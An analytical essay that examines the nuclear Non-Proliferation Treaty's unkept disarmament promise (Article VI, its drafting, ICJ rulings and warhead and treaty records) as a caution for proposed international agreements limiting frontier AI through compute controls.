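# The unmet disarmament promise of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning for AI bargains

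## The nuclear bargain and its AI counterpart

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and has been in force since 1970. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists 191 parties, nearly every state in the world.

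The treaty rests on an exchange. States without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspections to verify this. Five states that had already built and tested nuclear weapons kept them. In return, the five promised to help others use nuclear energy peacefully, and all parties, including these five, promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

In this exchange, a state that joins without nuclear weapons renounces them on the day it joins. The nuclear-armed states' commitment to disarm is a deferred promise, meaning one that a side is to keep only after the other side has done its part, and the treaty sets no date for it.

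Alexis Cudey argues in *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), a commentary for the London security think tank BASIC, that the treaty's parts were never meant to work separately. Non-nuclear states agreed to renounce nuclear weapons permanently and accept inspections because they expected both peaceful nuclear technology and good-faith disarmament in return. If disarmament stalls, Cudey writes, the treaty keeps its legal force but loses political legitimacy. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said more bluntly in May 2026 that nuclear-weapon states are wrong to assume they can neglect disarmament while everyone else keeps upholding non-proliferation.

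### The articles in outline

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes in full, is short. Six of its eleven articles set out the bargain.

In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states make the matching promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.

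Article III adds inspections, which the treaty calls safeguards. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects nuclear facilities. The agreement must cover all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Article III also sets deadlines. The original parties had to begin talks with the agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and their agreements had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks, so safeguards on their half of the bargain were due within about two years.

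Article IV protects every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits parties that can help spread these uses to co-operate in doing so, with due consideration for developing areas, but it sets no amounts or dates.

Article VI contains the disarmament promise. All parties undertake to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Unlike Article III, it sets no deadlines and provides for no inspectors.

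Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must describe those events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council. Only North Korea has used the clause. It gave notice in 1993, reversed course before the notice ran out, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003 (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Many parties do not recognise that withdrawal, and the UN's figure of 191 parties still includes North Korea. In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal from the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

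Article X also gave the treaty a first term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Until then, the states without nuclear weapons could withhold their consent to a renewal. The extension left their renunciation of these weapons with no end date, although the treaty still set no deadline for the disarmament negotiations they were owed.

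### The groups of states

A cut-off date decides which states may keep the weapons. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union (since succeeded by Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. France and China did not join until 1992, so only three of the five made the Article VI promise at the start. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Because the date is fixed, no country can become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by testing a bomb later.

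India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. As Finke notes, India and Pakistan first demonstrated working weapons after it entered into force, while Israel is commonly thought to have had them since before 1968. None of the three could join as a nuclear-weapon state. The fourth state outside the treaty is South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011.

Among the states that gave up the option of nuclear weapons, two groupings press hardest for the disarmament half of the bargain. The Non-Aligned Movement dates from 1961, when states that wished to side with neither Washington nor Moscow held their first summit in Belgrade. *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, lists 121 members, most of them developing countries. Some members, including India and Pakistan, are outside the treaty, so only those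 that are parties to it negotiate as a bloc at NPT meetings. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), delivered on this group's behalf in April, called Article VI an obligation that is neither optional nor conditional, and insisted that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to possess nuclear arsenals indefinitely. It also called on all four outsiders to join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

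The New Agenda Coalition is far smaller and cuts across the old Cold War camps. According to NTI's *New Agenda Coalition*, eight countries founded it in June 1998, after the 1995 extension had shown that many non-nuclear states did not think the five had done enough under Article VI to deserve an extension. Slovenia and Sweden later left. The remaining members are Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Only Egypt and South Africa also belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, so states outside that bloc share its complaint about disarmament. In its statement to the 2026 review conference (where the parties assess, normally every five years, how the treaty is being carried out), the New Agenda Coalition (2026) said that the balance of the "Grand Bargain" must be restored. It dismissed as unconvincing the familiar argument that disarmament can advance only once security conditions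 improve.

### Frontier AI and the control of chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Policy researchers often include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, cites the usual version, which covers highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Under either definition, a model may stop counting as frontier AI within a year, whereas a bomb built in 1966 still counts as a nuclear weapon.

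The incumbents are the states and companies that already have this capability, and the latecomers are the states that lack it and would have to accept limits on acquiring it.

Some researchers want such limits to be international. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, makes the case in stark terms. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that developers will build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that humanity could permanently lose control or die out. They also warn of risks that don't depend on AI escaping human control, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and military capabilities that tempt a state to strike first. They write that many experts put the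 chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Others put it much lower, and one of the standard objections to the nuclear analogy that Hatz lists is that there is no consensus on AI risk comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

For those who accept the danger, the argument for going beyond national rules is that if only the cautious stop, their rivals will carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimated that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Such limits therefore need the consent, or at least the acquiescence, of nearly every country, including those that have never trained a frontier model.

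Most proposals would enforce the limits through computing chips. Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and enormous computation, and only the computation depends on objects that an inspector can count. The chips are specialised and expensive, a developer needs thousands of them, and only a few firms make them and the equipment used to manufacture them. Hatz reports that researchers liken them to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build a nuclear bomb. A government can restrict chip exports, require owners to report where their chips are, or agree with other governments to cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train any one model.

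Hatz sets out two limits to the likeness, both of which proponents acknowledge. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find. And a finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which, unlike uranium, can spread by copying once someone releases or steals it.

Another difference, which affects any promise to relax the rules, is that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take roughly 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> in five years. A fixed limit on training operations would therefore allow increasingly capable models, and holding capability steady would require lowering the limit year after year. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, partly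 to avoid this problem. Either way, such an agreement would tend towards tighter restrictions, at least until someone solves the underlying safety problem.

### The ladder and the promise of later

Latecomers can object that the incumbents built their industries without any ceiling and now, having reached the top, propose to stop others from doing the same. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of controls based on computing power, makes this objection on behalf of the Global South, where it says that what richer countries call safety amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". It argues that a threshold of computing power that triggers regulation becomes a barrier to local developers and leaves their countries renting software and infrastructure from abroad. Meanwhile, people in those countries face harms that the threshold does not address, such as automated over-policing and imported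 surveillance systems.

The harm a threshold does depends on how high it is set. One set near the largest training runs would at first bind only a handful of developers, few of them in poor countries. One that starts low, or has to fall every year, would cover much smaller runs.

The objection predates the NPT. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled fissile raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance and warn that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals either. Hatz adds that clubs of advanced states in AI draw the same criticism as the nuclear regime, namely that they risk dividing the world into permanent ranks.

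A ceiling on AI training need not divide countries into two classes, as the NPT does. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would bind the United States and China too, and they list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks. This weakens the charge that those ahead are stopping others from catching up, but it doesn't refute it, because those ahead would keep their existing models, their engineers and most of the chips.

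The common reply to latecomers is that the arrangement will improve for them, either because the limits are temporary or because the benefits will be shared. Proposals often combine the two promises. To make limits temporary, an agreement can include what Finke calls a relaxation condition, such as progress in safety research or the passing of a fixed period. Once the condition is met, the limits loosen, for instance by raising the ceiling on computing power. Under benefit sharing, states without frontier AI accept the limits and receive access to its products, or computing power, money or know-how. "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", combines broad benefit sharing with restrictions on supplies to countries that stay out.

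Proponents have worked out the restrictions in far more detail than how they would be relaxed. Scher and colleagues specify ceilings and inspection methods, but they describe the conditions for lifting the limits as open to debate. Finke, who set out to fill that gap, observes that how such an agreement would end has received little attention. He found no ready model in arms control or environmental law, because none of the treaties he surveyed, including the NPT, lists specific criteria that would end it once met.

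Latecomers would thus give up a capability now, under inspection, and incumbents would loosen the rules or share the gains later. The non-nuclear states accepted the same order in 1968. Hatz relays other scholars' caution about drawing lessons from a single case. But the NPT has been in force for more than half a century, long enough to compare what the five nuclear-weapon states promised with what they did. How far does that record justify latecomers in believing the same kind of promise about AI?

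## What Article VI requires

Governments have argued since the treaty's early years about what the five nuclear-weapon states promised, and whether those states have kept their promise depends partly on the answer. Article VI is a single sentence of 48 words. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015), a study of the negotiations published by the London institute Chatham House, calls it "both essential and deeply flawed". Too few states might have signed the treaty without it, yet it commits nobody to any particular step.

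### The sentence taken apart

Article VI binds "each of the Parties to the Treaty", so it applies to Mexico and Japan as well as to Russia and the United States. Articles I to III, by contrast, give nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states different duties.

Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith". The drafters used the same verb, "undertakes", for the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, so this is a legal commitment. But the commitment is to pursue negotiations, and on a strict reading a state can do that even if talks never begin because no other state will negotiate.

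The negotiations are to cover ending the nuclear arms race, nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on "general and complete disarmament". General and complete disarmament, a common aim in UN diplomacy at the time, meant cutting all armed forces, including conventional ones, to roughly what states need to keep order at home. On the first two subjects, the parties need only negotiate about "effective measures", which can include steps short of a treaty.

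The only words about time in Article VI are "at an early date", which come directly after the arms race and before any mention of nuclear disarmament. Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, concludes that they apply only to the arms race and that the article gives no timing for disarmament. The grammar seems to support this reading. Even for the arms race, "early" is vague and could mean two years or twenty.

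Article VI provides very little basis for judging whether a state has kept its word. It sets no date for talks to begin or end, no limit on the number of warheads, and no forum for the talks. The words "strict and effective international control" describe the future treaty on general disarmament, so they give inspectors no role in the meantime. The treaty also sets no penalty for failing to negotiate.

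### How the wording came about

The original idea for a non-proliferation treaty did not include disarmament. A 1961 General Assembly resolution sponsored by Ireland envisaged only the exchange of promises that later became Articles I and II. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee held the detailed talks in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee, and its members included eight non-aligned states. China was not a member and France, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1967, left its seat empty, so two of the five future nuclear-weapon states took no part in drafting the disarmament promise.

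In September 1965 the eight non-aligned members asked for a treaty "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and to reduce and eliminate nuclear stocks. The words "or followed by" already allowed disarmament to come after the treaty. On 19 November the General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, which grew out of a draft by the same eight states and set the principles for the negotiation. A note to the General Assembly's *U.N. General Assembly Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966) records the vote as 93 to none, with Cuba, France, Guinea, Pakistan and Romania abstaining and Albania not taking part.

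Resolution 2028 called for a treaty with no loopholes that would be a step towards general disarmament and, more particularly, nuclear disarmament. It also called for what a delegate in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, later recalled as "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Critics of the nuclear-weapon states still appeal to this balance, but the resolution left open how much disarmament would balance a permanent renunciation of nuclear weapons, and whether the treaty itself had to contain it. India's ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, said in 1965 that the eight wanted disarmament measures to accompany the treaty but were not asking for the treaty to include them.

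Several governments asked for more than Article VI requires. India and Sweden proposed package deals that would tie non-proliferation to a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the production of enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons, and cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, wanted an article obliging the nuclear powers to halt the arms race and to reduce and eliminate their stockpiles. Burma supported this and suggested linking it to the treaty's periodic reviews. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom replied that insisting on such measures would make it impossible to agree on a treaty.

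The identical draft treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted on 24 August 1967 had no disarmament article. The two countries had spent much of the previous year negotiating privately over Articles I and II, especially over what the United States could still do with nuclear weapons based on its allies' soil. Canada had suggested that the treaty include a declaration of intent to begin nuclear arms control, and the two countries put language of that kind in the preamble, which sets out a treaty's purposes but imposes no duties.

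Most of the non-nuclear members thought this was too little. In September Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed an article under which the parties would "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards a list of specific objectives. According to Harries, Castañeda himself called the new duty an "imperfect obligation" and told the committee that demanding specific measures in the immediate future would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of the treaty. In January 1968 the superpowers submitted a revised draft that adopted Mexico's phrase about good faith but left out the list.

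Sweden, whose delegation Alva Myrdal led, made the last serious push to strengthen the article. Myrdal conceded that binding states to reach agreements would "hardly be feasible in legal terms" and that listing measures would be counterproductive. Sweden instead offered amendments to tighten the general wording, and the article reached its final form on 11 March 1968.

American allies as well as non-aligned states pressed for a disarmament clause. West Germany, Japan and Italy accepted that specific measures were out of reach but wanted a general commitment in recognition of what they were giving up. Franz Josef Strauss, a leading West German conservative, compared the treaty to a new Versailles. Harries points out that some of these governments were also pressing Washington for firmer nuclear protection, so they had reason not to insist on rapid disarmament.

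The treaty also lacks a penalty for failing to disarm. The United States offered regular reviews, at which dissatisfied states could complain, instead of binding steps. A British brief of January 1967, written for talks with the West Germans, described these reviews as a chance for non-nuclear states to "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Myrdal asked what action would follow if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden proposed making lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty. The other negotiators rejected this, and the reviews had no power to order anything.

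Scholars disagree about how much weight Article VI should carry. Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, calls it a "watered down" response to demands for a disarmament commitment. Mohamed Shaker, the Egyptian diplomat who wrote the standard three-volume history of the treaty, held that the treaty's reason for existing was non-proliferation. The law professor Daniel Joyner instead reads the treaty as a contract with three equal purposes, because the nuclear powers' first drafts dealt only with non-proliferation and the articles on peaceful energy and disarmament were added to win other states' consent. A review of Joyner's book for the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, accepts this drafting history but accuses him of choosing facts selectively. The negotiating record supports part of each account. The non-nuclear states did obtain Article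 VI in return for their consent, but they settled for much less than they had first asked because most of them feared new nuclear neighbours more than they resented an unequal treaty.

### A duty to negotiate or a duty to disarm

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The judges split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. The court found that either would generally be unlawful, but gave no definite answer for a state whose survival was at stake (International Court of Justice, 1996). It then turned to disarmament, reasoning that the law would stay unsettled as long as the weapons existed.

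The court read Article VI as containing "an obligation to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, through good-faith negotiation, and not only a duty to behave in a certain way. It called this a twofold obligation, to pursue negotiations and to conclude them, but set no deadline. All fourteen judges, including nationals of all five nuclear-weapon states, voted for the formal finding that states must "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament.

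It also gave little argument for the step from a duty to pursue negotiations to a duty to conclude them. In the passage on Article VI, the judges quoted the text, stated what it meant, and cited in support the general rule that states must perform treaties in good faith and a long series of UN resolutions favouring disarmament. They did not discuss the drafting record there.

Ford, who represented the United States on nuclear non-proliferation when the article appeared, attacks the opinion on several grounds. Advisory opinions do not bind states. Nobody had asked the court what Article VI means, so its remarks are a dictum, meaning a comment on a matter not before the judges. The American judge Stephen Schwebel made this last point at the time, though he voted for the finding. These objections limit the opinion's authority but do not show that it is wrong.

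Ford's textual argument is better. He writes that if the drafters had wanted states to conclude negotiations, they could easily have said so, just as they wrote plainly that non-nuclear states undertake not to acquire weapons. Articles I and II are less clear than this suggests. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025) shows that American officials deliberately chose ambiguous words there to protect the stationing of US nuclear weapons in allied countries. But the contrast between "not to acquire" and "to pursue negotiations" still holds, and the drafting history also supports Ford's reading. Myrdal, who had wanted binding measures, told the committee that a duty to reach agreements was hardly feasible in law, yet the court found almost exactly that duty in the article 28 years later.

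Ford also objects on logical grounds. An agreement needs at least two willing sides, so the lack of an agreement cannot by itself prove that any particular state broke its word. A state might offer serious terms for years and be refused every time. Ford allows that one could perhaps find the parties collectively in breach, but that would be of little help to a state relying on the promise, because it is hard to hold any one party responsible for a collective failure.

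Ford reads Article VI as requiring each party to make a genuine effort to bring about negotiations, so a state that does this complies even if no talks take place. The duty applies to every party. If the United States is in breach for lack of progress, he argues, so are most other parties, since hardly any of them work towards a treaty on general and complete disarmament. He adds that non-nuclear states also have duties under Article VI, because helping to end arms races includes helping to prevent new ones, for instance by acting against states that secretly seek nuclear weapons.

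Ford also cites the preamble, where the parties speak of easing tension "in order to facilitate" disarmament and of eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament". He infers from this order that nuclear-weapon states need not eliminate their arsenals before general disarmament arrives. Article VI gives this reading less support, because it lists nuclear disarmament as a separate subject of negotiation and does not make it wait for the general treaty.

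Ford accepts the odd result that a state complies if it sincerely seeks talks while its arms race escalates, whereas a state that ends the race without seeking talks may technically not comply. He calls the second outcome "surely preferable". He acknowledges that judging sincerity is somewhat subjective, and he considers his own government's record excellent by this test.

Even the narrower duty has substance, which Hood shows by setting out what international courts have required of good-faith negotiation in other disputes. In a 1969 case about the seabed boundaries between West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, the International Court of Justice held that negotiations must be meaningful, and that they are not when a party insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it". An arbitral tribunal went further and required parties to make every effort to compromise,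 even if that meant giving up positions they had once held inflexibly. Hood concludes that states that really negotiate in this way will in time reach disarmament, so the rival readings of Article VI end up close together and both require steady progress towards it.

The expectation that honest negotiation will lead to disarmament is too hopeful as a prediction, since governments can bargain this way for decades and still disagree about how to verify that a rival has destroyed its last warhead. It has more force as a standard of conduct. A nuclear-weapon state that declines to enter talks, or enters them determined to concede nothing, should have to justify itself even if Article VI requires only negotiation. A duty to negotiate seriously is the most one can confidently find in the text and drafting record.

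Some lawyers look for firmer content in what the parties agreed later. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for interpreting treaties, requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and of consistent later practice. Hood cites the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, for the view that a conference decision can count as such an agreement, whatever its form, if it expresses agreement in substance on interpretation. She applies this test to the 1985 review conference, whose final declaration said that the bans in Articles I and II serve to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". She thinks this confirms that the bans still apply in wartime, contrary to the American position that they would lapse.

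The obvious candidates for an agreed interpretation of Article VI are the disarmament commitments that the review conferences of 2000 and 2010 adopted by consensus, especially the thirteen "practical steps" of 2000. If these commitments count as such an interpretation, a state that abandons them departs from what the parties agreed the article requires. Ford agrees that a review conference could have adopted binding criteria for interpreting Article VI, but denies that the 2000 conference did. The conference described the steps as practical ways to implement the article, placed them in a report, and never said that they were the only ways or that the law required them. Some steps, such as carrying out an American-Russian arms treaty, could not apply to most parties. Even so, a state's record on the steps can count as evidence of its good faith, which Ford accepts when the record is favourable.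 He denies that failing to pursue all of them proves a breach.

### The Marshall Islands cases

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that was the site of extensive nuclear testing, filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. The NPT has no clause that sends disputes to a court, and the ICJ can hear a case between states only if both accept its jurisdiction. The United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had made general declarations accepting it. The other six did not consent, and the claims against them went no further. India and Pakistan are outside the NPT, so only the British case could test Article VI directly as a treaty obligation.

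The British case ended before the two sides argued the substance. The court decided it on one of the United Kingdom's five preliminary objections, that no legal dispute existed between the two countries when the Marshall Islands filed. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), a dispute requires that the respondent knew, or could not have failed to know, that the other side opposed its position.

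The Marshall Islands cited two public statements as evidence of a dispute. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states to intensify their disarmament efforts, which the court read as an appeal, not an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, its delegate said outright that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. But the United Kingdom did not attend, the conference concerned the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong. The two countries' voting records at the UN and the filing of the case itself did not establish a dispute either.

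The judges divided eight to eight, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote upheld the objection. The court then found, by nine votes to seven, that it could not proceed to the merits. India and Pakistan won on the same ground by nine votes to seven, according to the law firm Fietta's note *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. Mohammed Bedjaoui, who had presided over the 1996 opinion, sat in the British case as an additional judge and dissented.

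Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf, who also dissented, objected that the court had invented the awareness test. He thought that a dispute had begun before the filing and fully developed during the proceedings. The court ruled on a narrow ground and did not judge Britain's conduct under Article VI. Judge Hisashi Owada, who voted with the majority, noted that a new application might not meet the same objection, because Britain could now hardly claim to be unaware of the complaint.

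Peter Tomka believed that a dispute existed and voted against the British objection, but still voted to stop the case. In his view, disarmament depends on balancing the security of all the nuclear powers, so a court cannot judge whether one of them has negotiated in good faith without examining the positions of the others whose agreement it needed. Those others were not before the court, and most had refused to be. A better-drafted complaint would not remove this obstacle, and Ford had made much the same argument as Tomka about negotiation in general.

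Tomka also warned that if states must give notice of a claim before suing, the respondent can withdraw its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the meantime. In February 2017 the United Kingdom narrowed its acceptance, which now excludes claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also consented to the court's jurisdiction and are parties to the case.

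## How much disarmament has been delivered

No court has ruled on whether the five nuclear-weapon states have kept their promise, so governments and researchers judge them by results. Their conclusions depend on which results they count. The five have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but the treaties that limited the American and Russian arsenals have all lapsed, and the five have carried out only a few of the specific measures they agreed to in 2000 and 2010.

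### Warheads since 1968

The world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, when the NPT opened for signature, and about 70,500 in 1986, an increase of 81%. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, reproduces these estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, two specialists in counting nuclear arsenals. The American stockpile had already peaked in 1967, but the Soviet one grew almost fivefold over those 18 years. The parties had undertaken to negotiate an end to the arms race "at an early date", but it continued for most of the treaty's first two decades.

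Warhead numbers have since fallen a long way. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Their figures for the five nuclear-weapon states total 11,677. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) give the same world total for 2026 in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated, but the same researchers led both counts, so neither independently confirms the other.

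The table lists all intact warheads separately from the military stockpile, which excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The percentages compare all intact warheads in 2026 with the earlier estimates.

| State | 1968 | 1986 | 2026, all warheads | 2026, military stockpile | Change since 1968 | Change since 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29,224 | 24,401 | 5,042 | 3,700 | −83% | −79% |
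| Russia (Soviet Union) | 9,399 | 45,000 | 5,420 | 4,400 | −42% | −88% |
| United Kingdom | 280 | 300 | 225 | 225 | −20% | −25% |
| France | 36 | 355 | 370 | 290 | 10 times as many | +4% |
| China | 35 | 425 | 620 | 620 | 18 times as many | +46% |
| All five | 38,974 | 70,481 | 11,677 | 9,235 | −70% | −83% |

The older figures for the smaller arsenals are uncertain. Norris and Kristensen halved their estimate of China's arsenal in 2006 after receiving new information, so the 425 for 1986 is probably much too high, and China's arsenal has probably grown more since then than the figures here show. Britain has cut more than they show, because *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) reports new evidence that it had about 500 warheads at its peak in the 1970s. The American figures are the most reliable. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S.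 Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives an official stockpile of 29,561 warheads in 1968 and 3,748 in September 2023, a fall of 87%.

Warhead counts are also a crude measure of military power. Kristensen and colleagues reject comparing today's totals with those of the 1950s because modern forces are vastly more capable.

The world total of nuclear warheads keeps falling as Russia and the United States dismantle retired ones, of which each still has more than a thousand. Between January 2025 and January 2026 the total fell by 54, while the number in military stockpiles rose by 131. Of that rise, 91 warheads were added to the Russian figure by Kristensen and Korda, largely because they had reassessed Russia's short-range weapons. The other 40 are new Chinese, Indian and North Korean warheads. One year's change is therefore weak evidence, but the number available for use has risen for nine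 years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

Dismantlement is slowing too. The United States dismantled only 69 retired warheads in 2023, the fewest since 1994, according to the defence news site TWZ's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed*. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber the old ones dismantled each year, which would make even the total start to rise.

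### Binding limits, 1972 to 2026

Only the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have accepted treaty limits on the size of their nuclear forces. No treaty has capped the British, French or Chinese arsenals.

The two countries' first agreements, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years and restricted defences against missiles. They did not limit warheads, and the total kept climbing, partly because both sides went on fitting several warheads to a single missile. A second agreement on long-range weapons, signed in 1979, never entered into force. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

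Large cuts in long-range forces began with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, which allowed each side 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. START II, signed in 1993, would have lowered the limit but never took effect. A short treaty signed in 2002 set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges.

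None of these treaties obliged either country to destroy any warheads, as Kristensen and Norris point out, and the limits on long-range forces did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage. A government could comply by moving warheads from a missile to a depot. The two countries also made many of their deepest cuts without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of short-range weapons, without inspections, and the United States has since reduced its short-range arsenal by more than 90%. Both countries deserve credit for doing more than they had to, but the lack of a treaty also means that they could rebuild much of what they gave up without breaking any agreement. The United States still stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads.

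The limits on US and Russian nuclear weapons and missile defences have ended one by one. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, though it said it would respect the treaty's ceilings. New START allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

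Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. Donald Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) notes that the American and Russian arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

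On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no date. The five nuclear-weapon states had gone further in a joint statement of January 2022, which named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. A day after the Shenzhen meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of renewed talks on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

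The expiry allows either country to exceed the old ceiling, though it does not show that either has. Outsiders will find it harder to tell, because the data exchanges have ended as well. Both could add warheads fairly quickly by loading more onto missiles they already have.

### The steps of 2000 and the actions of 2010

The 2000 and 2010 review conferences tried to turn Article VI into measurable commitments. The thirteen practical steps agreed in 2000 included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their nuclear arsenals. The 2010 action plan contained 64 actions, the first 22 on disarmament, and repeated much of the 2000 list. The record on the main commitments is as follows.

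| Commitment | Adopted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the nuclear test-ban treaty into force | 2000 and 2010 | Not in force |
| Hold no test explosions in the meantime | 2000 and 2010 | None of the five has openly tested since 1996 |
| Negotiate a ban on producing bomb material | 2000 and 2010 | Never negotiated |
| Bring START II into force, conclude START III and preserve the 1972 treaty on missile defences | 2000 | None of these happened |
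| Bring New START into force and carry it out | 2010 | In force from 2011, expired in 2026 without a successor |
| Reduce nuclear arsenals of all types | 2000 and 2010 | Further American and Russian cuts, now slow; Chinese stockpile growing |
| Make reductions irreversible | 2000 and 2010 | No binding arrangement; Britain and France have reversed course |
| Put surplus bomb material under international verification | 2000 and 2010 | A joint American, Russian and IAEA scheme ended in 2002 before anyone applied it |
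| Give nuclear weapons a smaller role in security policy | 2000 and 2010 | SIPRI finds that states rely on them more |
| Disclose more and report regularly | 2000 and 2010 | All five reported in 2014; Britain and France have since become more secretive |

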